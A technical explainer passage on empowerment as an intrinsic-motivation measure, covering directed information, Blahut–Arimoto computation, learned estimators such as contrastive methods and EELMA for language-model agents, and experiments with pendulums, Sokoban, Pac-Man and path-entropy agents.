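Feedback creates a difficulty for the mathematics, because influence now runs both ways. Suppose the agent always presses left when the lamp is red and right when it is green. Door 1 opens every time. The button it presses tells an observer the color of the lamp, so there is 1 bit of mutual information between the agent's actions and everything it observes, the lamp included. But that bit went from the world to the agent. Philippe Capdepuy's solution, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) adopts as its starting point, is to replace mutual information with directed information:

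I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁), adding up over the steps t

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the next observation, beyond what the earlier observations already provide. When the agent follows its rule, the lamp's color does not depend on the agent's action, and once the color is known, the button adds no information about the door. Both terms are therefore zero, as they should be. If the agent instead presses a button at random, the second term is 1 bit, because the button then determines which door opens.

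### The final reading or the whole path

Directed information adds up the influence of actions throughout the course of events, whereas the original formula uses only the final sensor reading. Klyubin and colleagues mentioned from the start that a sequence of readings could replace the last one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) has separate settings for how long the agent acts, how long it then waits, and how much of what follows counts.

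*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses the closed-loop version of empowerment over the whole path, the combination that gives the highest value. This value is at least as high as the open-loop value, because an agent that can react can also follow a fixed sequence of actions. It is also at least as high as the value for the final state alone, because the path includes the final state.

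Using the whole path as the outcome can give a higher empowerment value but isn't necessarily better. In a deterministic world, empowerment then equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable paths. On the endless grid, each of the 3,125 five-step sequences traces a different path, so empowerment rises from 5.93 to 11.6 bits. Two routes to the same cell count as two options, which brings back the fault of counting actions separately when they lead to the same place. In the lamp example, if the outcome includes the lamp as well as the door, it reveals which button the agent pressed. Even an agent that chose the button in advance then scores 1 bit, though it still can't open the door it wants. The whole path makes sense if the route matters for its own sake, as it might for a dancer, but the final reading is better for an agent that only cares where it ends up.

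### What the agent knows and what it believes

The channel has so far described the actual effects of actions, but an agent calculating its own empowerment has only its beliefs about those effects. Wilson and colleagues therefore distinguish objective empowerment, which uses the true probabilities, from subjective empowerment, which uses the probabilities the agent believes. Someone who presses the button at a pedestrian crossing, unaware that it isn't connected, has subjective but not objective empowerment over the traffic lights.

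The example is a simplified T-shaped maze. One arm has cheese at its end and the other gives a shock, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can go left, go right or visit a cue that shows an arrow pointing to the cheese. An agent that enters either arm is trapped there and keeps observing the same thing whatever it does next. The horizon is one step.

At the start, the agent expects cheese or a shock with equal probability from either arm, so going left and going right count as a single option. Visiting the cue is a second option, so the agent's subjective empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After the agent sees the arrow at the cue, it expects a different observation from each of its three actions, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. If it enters an arm instead, its empowerment drops to zero. The cheese stays in the same place throughout, so the agent gains 0.585 bits at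 the cue only because it has learned where the cheese is.

An agent's knowledge affects its empowerment even when it has no false beliefs. Salge and colleagues compare an agent that knows exactly which state it is in, one that knows only roughly, and one that doesn't know at all. On average, the first has at least as much empowerment as the second, and the second at least as much as the third. In the lamp example, an agent about to press a button has 1 bit of empowerment if it can see the lamp and none if it can't. This ordering doesn't hold for mistaken beliefs, because they can make an agent overestimate its influence as easily as underestimate it.

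To rank situations for an agent that is still learning, one has to include its beliefs in the state. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) does this for an agent looking for hidden food. It calculates empowerment for each combination of the agent's situation and its belief about the food, and works out how that belief would change along each possible action sequence.

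Subjective empowerment also depends on how one divides up the agent's observations. Wilson and colleagues had a ready-made software version of the maze in which the agent also observes its own position. Going left and going right then always produce different observations, wherever the cheese is, so empowerment is at its maximum from the first step and visiting the cue can't raise it. They designed a simpler maze for this reason, and suggest calculating empowerment only over the observations the agent has preferences about.

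### Every outcome counts the same

Empowerment fixes three of the four faults of simple counts, but it still treats all distinguishable outcomes alike because its formula has no term for what matters to the agent. Klyubin and colleagues mention an agent that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash of light that its own eyes can see. Empowerment is higher when the agent keeps both its eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

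Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a more troubling case, in which a robot decides what a person can control. It can give her a board of seven switches unrelated to her goals, or it can let her reach any one of her four goals. With the switches, she can flip one or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits. With the goals, she can reach one of the four at any of the three steps or not at all, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximized her empowerment would give her the switches. Counting only the final states reduces the figures to 6 and 2.32 bits, but the robot would still choose the switches.

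A longer horizon helps with some bad outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent eaten by a predator has zero empowerment, because all its actions then have the same effect. Suppose outcomes 5 and 6 of the three-door room each lead to four further outcomes, while outcome 7 is a fall down the stairs after which the agent can't move. Over two steps the agent can reach 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 outcomes, which gives it 3.17 bits of empowerment. It would have 3.58 bits if the third door also led to four outcomes, so the dead end does lower its empowerment. But if somebody bricked up the third door, the agent would have only eight outcomes, or 3 bits, so it still has more empowerment with the option of falling down the stairs than without it.

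## Computing empowerment, and the proxies used in its place

The usual way to search for the best action probabilities is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It can approximate the capacity to any precision, but it needs the whole channel table, which soon becomes too large to write down. Researchers who work with robots, images or text therefore use substitutes, some of which measure something other than empowerment.

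### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The algorithm repeatedly shifts probability toward the action sequences whose outcomes stand out from the rest.

1. Give every action sequence a the same probability p(a).
2. Work out how likely each outcome o is overall: q(o) = Σ p(a) p(o | a), adding up over the sequences.
3. Score each sequence by how much its outcomes differ from that overall mix: D(a) = Σ p(o | a) log₂ [p(o | a) / q(o)], adding up over the outcomes.
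4. Calculate the average score, Σ p(a) D(a), which is the mutual information at the current probabilities. Stop if the highest score is only slightly above it.
5. Otherwise multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power D(a), rescale the results so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

The capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score, so the error in the estimate is at most the gap between them. Yu (2009), in *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence*, gives a stopping rule based on this gap and proves that the mutual information never falls from one round to the next.

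In the three-door room, one update is enough. If all four actions start at 1/4, A and B score 2 bits each, while C and D score 1 bit each because they share a door. Step 5 multiplies the probabilities by 4, 4, 2 and 2. After rescaling, A and B have 1/3 each and C and D have 1/6 each, so the agent uses each door a third of the time.

Noise makes the search longer. Jung and colleagues describe a world with three states and two actions, which one can call "stay" and "go". In state 1, staying works 90% of the time and otherwise moves the agent to state 2. Going takes it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. In state 2 both actions are reliable, and going leads to state 3, which the agent can never leave. Over two steps from state 1, the algorithm proceeds like this:

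| Sequence | Chance of ending in states 1, 2, 3 | Starting probability | Score D in bits | After one update | After two updates | At the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 0.81, 0.19, 0 | 0.250 | 1.398 | 0.324 | 0.345 | 0.361 |
| Stay, go | 0, 0.72, 0.28 | 0.250 | 0.429 | 0.165 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Go, stay | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.546 | 0.179 | 0.151 | 0.222 |
| Go, go | 0, 0, 1 | 0.250 | 1.434 | 0.332 | 0.379 | 0.416 |
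| Mutual information in bits | | 0.952 | | 1.062 | 1.089 | 1.118 |

At the start, the capacity is known only to lie between 0.952 and 1.434 bits, and two updates narrow that range to between 1.089 and 1.170. The final value of 1.118 bits is equivalent to 2.17 effective options, the figure that Jung and colleagues report.

At the maximum, the probability of "stay, go" is zero, because its outcomes are a blurred version of those of "go, stay". Near the maximum, each round reduces that probability by only about 13%, so it takes dozens of rounds to get close to zero. Yu shows that the algorithm is slow in general when the rows of the table overlap heavily. On 100 random channels with two inputs and eight outputs, the ordinary version sometimes took hundreds of rounds, while a variant that first subtracts what the rows have in common never took more than 16.

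If we skip the search and keep the equal probabilities, the result can't exceed the capacity, but it can fall far below it. Jung and colleagues imagine an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. The agent can choose between two states, so its empowerment is 1 bit. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, because the agent takes the last action only 1% of the time. Longer horizons cause the same problem when most action sequences end in a trap.

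The size of the table is usually a bigger obstacle than the number of rounds. Fasoulakis (2024), in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm*, proves that the rounds needed to get within a small fixed error grow only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rows. But every round goes through the whole table, and each extra step in the horizon multiplies the number of rows by the number of actions. With five actions, a horizon of ten steps requires nearly 10 million rows. An agent that compares states needs a separate table for each one.

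The substitutes differ in what they require and in how their results relate to the capacity:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Relation to capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | The channel table | Information carried by random actions | Lower bound |
| Monte Carlo | A distribution of final states for each action sequence | An estimate and the best action probabilities | Approximates it |
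| Linear-Gaussian | The response to small actions, a noise level and an energy budget | The capacity of a simplified channel | Approximates it if actions are weak |
| Variational | Sampled actions and outcomes | Information that a trained guesser can recover | Lower bound, apart from sampling error |
| Contrastive | Recorded behavior | Influence of the agent's usual actions | Replaces it |
| Spread | Simulated runs | Variety of final states | Replaces it |

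### Sampling continuous states

A robot's position can take any value, so its possible outcomes can't be put in a finite list. Jung and colleagues keep the list of actions finite but let the state vary continuously. For each action sequence, they need a probability distribution over final states, such as a bell curve with a known center and width. A program draws sample final states from each distribution. It divides each sample's likelihood under the sequence that produced it by its likelihood under the mix of all sequences, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. This average replaces the score in step 3 of the algorithm, and the other steps stay the same.

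The Monte Carlo method estimates an average by drawing random samples. The estimate can be too high or too low, but the error shrinks with more samples. This takes more computation than before, because the program has to check every sample against every sequence. The computation therefore grows with the square of the number of sequences. For an agent with five actions, each extra step in the horizon multiplies it by 25.

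When the agent doesn't know what its actions do, Jung and colleagues fit a statistical model to the transitions it has observed and chain the model's one-step predictions. Each step starts from the average outcome of the previous prediction and ignores that prediction's uncertainty. The final states therefore look more predictable than they are, which tends to inflate the empowerment estimate. Jung and colleagues consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they use.

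### Measuring sensitivity to small actions

*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* avoids listing the sequences by treating an agent's actions as small pushes on a system that would otherwise follow its own course. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same method in steps. The first step is to follow the system without pushes and calculate how far a small push at each moment would shift the final state. The next is to assume that the pushes are drawn at random from a bell curve, with limited total energy, and to add some noise to the sensor that reads the final state. Information theory has an exact formula for the capacity of this simplified channel.

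If the agent can shift the final state in only one direction, the formula is

empowerment ≈ ½ log₂(1 + g²P / σ²)

The gain g is the distance that a push of size 1 moves the final state, P is the energy budget and σ² is the variance of the sensor noise. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* writes the gain as g rather than g², but the version in Shah and colleagues implies the square.

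With several directions, one divides the energy among them and adds up a term like this for each. The best division is called water-filling, because it resembles water poured into a vessel with an uneven floor, which fills the deepest parts first. Suppose the gains are 3 and 1 and the noise variance is 1. With an energy budget of 0.5, the agent should put all of it into the direction with the higher gain, which gives 1.23 bits. With a budget of 2, it should put 1.44 there and 0.56 into the other direction, for a total of 2.22 bits.

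Each extra step in the horizon adds one more push to the calculation instead of multiplying the number of action sequences, so long horizons become practical to compute. However, the method accounts only for the effects of weak actions. If a door opens only when kicked hard, the response to a gentle push does not reveal that it can open.

*Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel, 2019) extended the idea to agents that see only images and don't know how their world works. Neural networks were trained to turn images and action sequences into vectors, so that the vector for the final image depends linearly on the vector for the actions. Water-filling then gives the capacity between these vectors. For a pendulum, the resulting empowerment map looked similar to one earlier researchers had calculated from the true equations.

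### Why the noise level matters

In a simulation with continuous states and no noise, nearly every action sequence leads to a slightly different state. Jung and colleagues point out that empowerment is then at its maximum almost everywhere. An agent with five actions and a horizon of three steps would have an empowerment of log₂ 125 = 6.97 bits in nearly every state, so it couldn't use empowerment to rank them. Jung and colleagues therefore add a little artificial noise, which one can interpret as a limit on how precisely the agent acts or perceives.

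The amount of noise affects more than the size of the numbers. Suppose a sled can be on a rail or on open floor. On the rail, a push of size 1 moves it 4 cm along a single line. On the floor the same push moves it only 2 cm, but in either of two perpendicular directions. With an energy budget of 1, the formula gives:

| Typical sensor error | On the rail | On open floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 2.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
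| 1 mm | 5.32 bits | 7.65 bits |

Replacing the coarse sensor with the fine one reverses the ranking, giving the floor higher empowerment than the rail. Greater precision adds information in every direction the agent controls, so at very low noise the state with the most controllable directions has the highest empowerment, even if the agent can barely move in some of them. At high noise, only the direction with the largest gain matters. Energy and noise enter the formula only as a ratio, so changing the assumed strength of the agent's actions can also reverse the ranking.

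Where the noise enters also matters. A gust of wind that acts on the sled the way a push does is amplified along with the push. If that were the only noise, the gain would cancel out of the ratio in a system with one direction and a single push, and a sensitive state would score no higher than a sluggish one. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* therefore treats noise in the final observation as essential for comparing states.

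A designer who picks the noise level for a simulation also decides how small a difference is worth controlling. This decision is harder to see when Zhao and colleagues' method works from images. The method assumes noise of size 1 in the learned vectors, so the smallest difference that counts depends on whatever scale the networks learn.

### Learning the estimate from experience

Other methods skip the channel table and train a neural network on samples of what the agent did and what followed. One way is to have the network guess the actions from the outcome. If it guesses well, the outcome must carry information about them. For any guesser that assigns probability g(a | o) to the sequence a after seeing the outcome o,

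I(A; O) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ g(a | o)

This is a variational lower bound. Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende used one for empowerment in 2015. Zhao and colleagues list this method among those that can work from images and without a model of the world but need heavy sampling.

The bound can be loose. In the unreliable room, suppose the agent takes all four actions equally often, so H(A) is 2 bits. A guesser that assigns 70% to the intended action and 10% to each of the others recovers the full 0.643 bits. An overconfident guesser that assigns 97% and 1% instead gets a bound of −0.02 bits. Training would normally correct the overconfidence, but if the guesser is better in some states than in others, the bounds can rank the states wrongly. More data helps only slowly, since a reliable lower bound requires exponentially many samples without assumptions about the distribution, according to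 a proof cited by Zhao and colleagues.

Contrastive methods replace the guessing of actions with a matching task. Myers, Ellis and colleagues, in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), used one to train assistants that increase a person's influence. The network sees a state and has to pick out the state that really came later from a set of decoys taken from other moments. It learns to do this once with knowledge of the person's action and once without. The difference between its two scores estimates

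log [P(later state | state, action) / P(later state | state)]

Averaged over the person's behavior, this is the mutual information between one action and a later state. The method doesn't search for the action probabilities that would maximize it, so it estimates effective empowerment, the influence the person has when acting as they currently do. The scores can also be off by an unknown constant. The constant is the same whatever the assistant does, so it doesn't affect the assistant's training, but it makes the scores unreliable as measurements in bits.

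In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) adapted the method to programs that act through text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but counting distinct texts treats them as two. Their estimator, EELMA, first passes each text through a language model that gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. In two small games where they could compute effective empowerment directly, the estimates for different states had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values. When they reworded the games' descriptions at random, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits in one game and 0.13 in the other, compared with 0.30 and 0.44 for counting.

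These estimates depend on the agent as well as the state. In one game, Song and colleagues stopped telling the agent to reason before acting, and its effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the available moves and their effects were the same. EELMA isn't a bound either, because each of its two training scores relates to a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true value. Some of its estimates were negative, which mutual information can't be.

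Song and colleagues tested whether effective empowerment could indicate an agent's capability without requiring a set of test goals. On WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, it had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 with average reward in three of four task domains. In the fourth the relationship was flat, and across all four domains the correlation was 0.39. On τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, the correlation was 0.71 overall, but the relationship reversed in the retail tasks. There, smaller models invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages. Because the messages depended on the commands, the empowerment estimate was high, even though the models almost never solved a task. The evidence comes from only four models on WebArena and three on τ-bench, none of them recent.

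### Using spread in place of control

Some methods return to measuring how varied future states are. *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*, by Du and co-authors (2020), also trains an assistant to increase a person's influence. As Myers and colleagues describe it, the method simulates random actions by the person and computes the variance of the final states. Franzmeyer and co-authors similarly reward an assistant for the number of states that another agent can reach.

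If every action has one certain result, empowerment is exactly the logarithm of the number of distinct final states. Even then, variance can rank states differently from empowerment. An agent that can end in either of two cells ten steps apart has 1 bit of empowerment, and its final position has a variance of 25. If it can instead end in any of five neighboring cells, its empowerment rises to 2.32 bits but the variance falls to 2. Variance does give the same ranking as empowerment in the linear-Gaussian case with one direction, provided that the noise is the same in every state. The variance of the final reading is then g²P + σ², which rises and falls with the gain g.

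Once the noise differs between states, measures of spread can't tell an agent's influence from luck. The table shows what random actions would produce in the three rooms if the outcome numbers were positions along a line:

| | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the final position | 5.25 | 1.25 | 0.69 |
| Entropy of the final position, in bits | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
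| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0.643 | 1.585 |

Both measures of spread rank the rooms in the opposite order from empowerment, because they don't subtract the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. An assistant that maximized spread could therefore raise its score by making a person's surroundings more random, for example by moving her from the three-door room to the lottery room.

Song and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared EELMA with measures of variety. On τ-bench, the more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls, and the entropy of the states a model visited correlated with reward at −0.71, while EELMA correlated with it at 0.71. On WebArena, the correlations for measures of variety ranged from −0.04 to 0.16.

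Myers and colleagues tested their contrastive method against AvE with simulated people. In a grid world, the assistant could move obstacles while the person walked to a goal. With two obstacles, both methods eventually earned about the same reward, and AvE learned faster. With five, seven or ten obstacles the contrastive method earned more, and AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random. They also used the cooking game Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen:

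| Kitchen layout | Contrastive method | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

Myers and colleagues attribute the gap to how well each method scales to complicated environments. Their scores measure the rewards the pairs earned, not how accurately either method estimated empowerment. The methods also differ in more than their treatment of noise, since the contrastive one learns from the person's actual behavior while AvE simulates random actions. Without a test that varies only the noise, it's unclear how much of AvE's poor performance came from counting luck as influence.

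## Choosing actions by the empowerment of the states they lead to

An agent that chooses actions by empowerment can look at the states one action away or plan for all the states it will pass through later.

### Greedy and long-run rules

The greedy rule considers each action available now. The agent predicts the next state, calculates its empowerment, and takes the action whose next state scores highest. If an action can lead to several states, the agent averages their scores:

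score of action a in state s = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × empowerment of s′

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway outside the three rooms, and one action leads to each. It chooses the three-door room, which has the highest empowerment at 1.585 bits. If that action took the agent to the lottery room half the time, the action's score would drop to 0.79 bits. The agent would still prefer it to entering the unreliable room, which has 0.643 bits, and would therefore accept an even chance of having no influence at all.

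When Jung and colleagues had an agent learn to predict the effects of its actions, they simplified the calculation by scoring only the average predicted state. They report that this didn't change their results. The simplification could matter elsewhere. For example, if a jump could land a robot on either side of a ditch, the average predicted state would be in the ditch.

Ji and colleagues define a long-run rule, which treats the empowerment of every visited state as a reward. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

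E[Σ γᵗ × empowerment of sₜ], adding up over the steps t

As before, the discount factor γ makes later states count for less. Suppose an agent can stay in a room with 2 bits of empowerment, or walk through a corridor with 1 bit to a hall with 3 bits. A greedy agent stays, because the corridor scores lower than the room. For a long-run agent, counting from the next step on, staying is worth 2/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth 1 + 3γ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, these values are 20 and 28, so the agent leaves. It would stay only if γ were below one half.

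### How the horizon changes the preferred state

Both rules depend on the horizon over which the agent calculates empowerment. In a simple example, two three-by-three-cell rooms sit side by side, separated by a wall with a one-cell doorway in the middle. An agent can wait or move one cell up, down, left or right, and every move works. The table gives the number of cells the agent can end up in, and its empowerment is the logarithm of that number.

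| Horizon | Far corner of a room | Center of a room | Beside the doorway | In the doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 steps | 6 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 steps | 8 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| 4 steps | 10 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| 5 steps | 11 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| 8 steps | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

With a horizon of one step, the doorway has empowerment as low as a corner's. With two steps the centers of the rooms have the highest empowerment, and with three or four steps the doorway does. At five steps the doorway ties with the cells on either side of it, and at eight steps all 19 cells tie, so empowerment gives the agent no reason to move.

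Ties can also occur when better states are close by. With a horizon of two steps, an agent in the doorway can wait or step into either room, and each action leads to a cell that scores 9. The greedy rule therefore ranks these actions equally, although a cell that scores 10 is only two steps away. The long-run rule sends the agent to the center of one of the rooms, but it doesn't help with a horizon of eight steps, because every policy then earns the same total.

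When the horizon is short, a useful place can have no effect on the empowerment of states farther away. In the taxi problem, Jung and colleagues found that a waiting passenger raises three-step empowerment at the passenger's location and up to two steps away, because a taxi two steps away can drive there and pick the passenger up within three steps. Farther away, the passenger has no effect. Anthony and colleagues add that different parts of one world may need different horizons, so a single fixed horizon is unlikely to suit all of them.

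### Having options and using them

An agent that follows the long-run rule seeks states with high potential empowerment, but it may not exert any influence there. According to Ji and colleagues, the distinction between potential and effective empowerment goes back to Capdepuy, who called effective empowerment "actualized".

Ji and colleagues define effective and potential empowerment in terms of skills. A skill is a policy picked by a label, so different labels produce different behavior. The agent draws a label Z uniformly at random and follows the matching policy until a random stopping time. With γ at 0.9, it stops after nine steps on average. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the label and the state where the agent stops. Potential empowerment is the highest effective empowerment any set of skills could achieve from the same starting state.

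In the three-door room, where one action is enough to reach an outcome, an agent with three labels could use a different door for each. Its effective empowerment would then equal its potential empowerment. If it took action B for all three labels, its effective empowerment would be zero.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot on a hill that is easier to descend than to climb. A policy that maximizes long-run potential empowerment makes the robot climb to the summit and stay there, because many routes lead down from it. Skills that maximize effective empowerment use those routes, each taking the robot down a different side.

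Skill-learning methods based on mutual information maximize effective empowerment, though some of their inventors call it simply "empowerment". These methods usually train skills from one fixed starting state, so the robot learns to reach different places from that state but not to look for a better one. A good set of skills can still help it find a better one, because the skills indicate how much potential empowerment their starting state has. But Ji and colleagues know of no earlier method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in continuous, high-dimensional state spaces.

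### Balancing a pendulum without a reward

Jung and colleagues tested the greedy rule on a simulated pendulum, a pole with a motor at one end. The pole starts hanging straight down. Holding it out horizontally would take a torque of 9.81 newton-meters, but the motor can produce only 5, so it has to swing the pole back and forth to build up energy.

Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chose one of five torques. It predicted where each would leave the pole and calculated the three-step empowerment of that state from 125 torque sequences, with a little artificial noise. The agent swung the pole up without detours and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. It behaved much like an optimal controller that Jung and colleagues had given the explicit goal of getting the pole upright as fast as possible.

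An upright pole is unstable, so small differences in torque decide which way it falls and how fast. The agent can therefore reach more distinguishable states from the upright position than from the bottom, where gravity keeps pulling the pole back. Choosing actions by empowerment also kept a simulated bicycle upright from a wide range of starting angles. A bicycle that has fallen stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero.

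The agent had no reward, but the researchers had a desired behavior in mind for each task. They looked for the shortest horizon that produced it, and set the noise and the time step by trial and error. For a third task, in which a two-link gymnast had to swing up into a handstand, they added a ready-made balancing action that works only near the handstand. The experiments show that empowerment can lead to these behaviors with suitable settings, but not that an agent would find such settings on its own.

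In a second experiment the agent had to learn how the pendulum moves while controlling it. The program raised the score of any action whose result it couldn't yet predict well, so that the agent would try it. The pendulum went back to its starting position every 500 steps, and after three such episodes the agent's performance had leveled off. R-MAX, a standard learning algorithm with an explicit goal, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states, but then did somewhat better at that goal than the empowerment agent.

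The difference in speed isn't all due to empowerment. R-MAX kept a separate record for each cell of a grid and had to discover where the goal was, whereas the empowerment agent used a smooth statistical model that generalizes from a few observations. Jung and colleagues explain that R-MAX couldn't use such a model to find the goal, because the cost is the same nearly everywhere and the model would soon have predicted that cost everywhere.

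### Soft horizons

A greedy agent gives the same weight to every state it could reach at the end of the horizon, including any dead ends. Anthony and colleagues designed soft-horizon empowerment to account for what comes after that horizon. The agent plans over a first horizon of n steps and makes only a rough forecast over a second horizon of m steps. The method also limits how many plans the agent can keep.

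1. List the n-step action sequences. In a deterministic world, one sequence for each reachable state is enough.
2. Extend every sequence by all possible sequences of m further steps, and calculate the capacity of the channel from these longer sequences to the final states.
3. For each n-step sequence, average the probabilities of the final states over all its extensions. This is a forecast of where the agent could be if it continued at random.
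4. Group sequences whose forecasts overlap. The designer sets the number of groups, and an algorithm called the information bottleneck looks for a grouping that preserves as much information as possible about the final state.
5. From each group, keep the sequence whose extensions contribute most to the capacity calculated in step 2.

The groups serve as rough strategies. In an open grid, sequences that end in neighboring cells have similar futures, so each group covers a region. Without the second horizon, the algorithm treats neighboring cells only as different outcomes and groups them arbitrarily.

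The last step favors outcomes that leave options open. In the earlier version of the three-door room, outcomes 5 and 6 each lead to four further outcomes, and outcome 7 is a fall down the stairs. With n and m both at 1, the capacity is again 3.17 bits, and each of the nine final outcomes contributes 0.35 bits. Actions A and B contribute 1.41 bits each, and the door to the stairs only 0.35, so an agent that can keep just one action takes A or B. Without the second horizon, all three doors would contribute equally.

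Anthony and colleagues tried this on a puzzle modeled on Sokoban, a game in which a player can push boxes around a small maze but can't pull them. They removed the usual target positions, so the game had no goal. A box blocked the doorway to another room. The player had to choose two of the 256 possible four-step sequences, with a second horizon of three steps. In 95.3% of the results from 1,000 runs, the player either pushed the box aside to clear the doorway or pushed it into the doorway, and the two outcomes were nearly equally common.

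With a second horizon of five steps, the player usually left the box alone. In 92.7% of the results it stood just below the box, where it could still push the box to either side. This position had 5.25 bits of empowerment, compared with 4.95 if the player had cleared the doorway right away. The test ended after four steps, but a player that planned again by the same rule might keep postponing the push, since pushing the box to one side would still remove the option of pushing it to the other.

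A larger puzzle had three boxes, each in a small side room where a wrong push would trap it for good. The player planned 14 steps ahead, which allows 268 million action sequences but only 229 final states. Only 13 of the sequences get a box out as far as 14 steps permit. The player could keep four sequences, and its second horizon was five steps. Over 100 runs, it fully recovered the individual boxes 81%, 43% and 69% of the time, and all three in 35% of runs. Four final states picked at random would include any particular one less than 2% of the time.

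The Pac-Man experiment left out the pills and the score. Three ghosts chased the player through a maze by the shortest route, and each avoided routes that another ghost was already using, so they tended to surround him. A player who was caught could no longer move. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of a first horizon n from 1 to 4 and a second horizon m from 0 to 4. With m at zero, the player didn't try to escape, and increasing n didn't help. He survived longer with m at one, and longer still with each further step.

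The player with m at zero doesn't follow the greedy rule, although Anthony and colleagues describe him as using standard empowerment. He picks the sequence that adds most to his current empowerment, and a sequence that ends in capture can add as much as any other. A greedy agent would score the state after capture at zero bits and avoid capture if it were one move away, so the poor results with m at zero are not evidence against the greedy rule.

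The player also often moved back and forth between two cells until a ghost was directly behind it, because a ghost in that position is completely predictable. This increased the player's control over the future, but few human players would choose to keep a ghost that close.

In a final test, Anthony and colleagues compared the method with a program that maximized average mobility over the same number of steps. The player started on top of a wall between two rooms and could drop into either one, but couldn't climb back. In half of the runs, every move in the eastern room took the player in the wrong direction. The soft-horizon player went west all 1,000 times, while the mobility program went east in about a quarter of its runs. Maximizing mobility gave no reason to avoid the eastern room, where the player had as many moves as in the western one but couldn't predict their effects. The test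 relies on open-loop planning, because a player who could react would notice the problem after one step and correct for it.

### The objection that empowered agents settle down

Neither the greedy agent nor the long-run one has a reason to move once it reaches the best state it can find, as long as it can stay there. The robot on the hill remains at the summit, and the pendulum stays upright. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, consider this a drawback, because animals keep moving and trying things even when nothing rewards them for it. They propose that agents should instead make their future paths as varied as possible:

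value of s = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ))], adding up over the steps t

The first entropy measures how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is, and the second how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The weights α and β determine how much each entropy counts. The paper shows that a sum of this kind is the only measure under which rarer paths count for more, a path's value changes smoothly with its probability, and the value of a path is the sum of the values of its parts.

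An agent that maximizes this quantity differs from a random one because it has to stay alive to keep its behavior varied. Death would leave it with a single action forever, which has no entropy. In one simulated world, the agent wandered through four rooms while it had energy, then headed almost straight for food when its energy ran low. An agent that moved at random starved before it had explored much of the world.

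Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a greedy empowerment agent with a five-step horizon in the same four rooms. It moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, visiting only a small part of the world. They also compared the empowerment and path-entropy objectives on a cart with a pole balanced on top, where a run ends if the pole leans more than 36 degrees or the cart hits a boundary. The empowerment agent kept the pole near upright, while the path-entropy agent swung it from side to side, which they call dancing. They report the results as plots of where each agent went and give no overall score.

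The comparison favors path entropy in two ways. Path entropy directly rewards varied behavior, so it would be surprising if the empowerment agent had shown more of it. The agents also differed in how far ahead they planned. In the four rooms, the path-entropy agent took account of its whole future, with γ at 0.99, so a step 100 moves away counted 37% as much as an immediate one. An empowerment agent using the long-run rule would have been a closer match and might have explored further before settling, but it would still have had no reason to keep moving afterward.

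Path entropy has its own weakness, which the three rooms illustrate. The table shows the reward, in bits, that an agent could get from one action in each room when α = 1.

| | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path entropy with β = 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Path entropy with β = 1 | 6 | 3.36 | 2 |
| Path entropy with β = −1 | 0 | 0.643 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0.643 | 1.585 |

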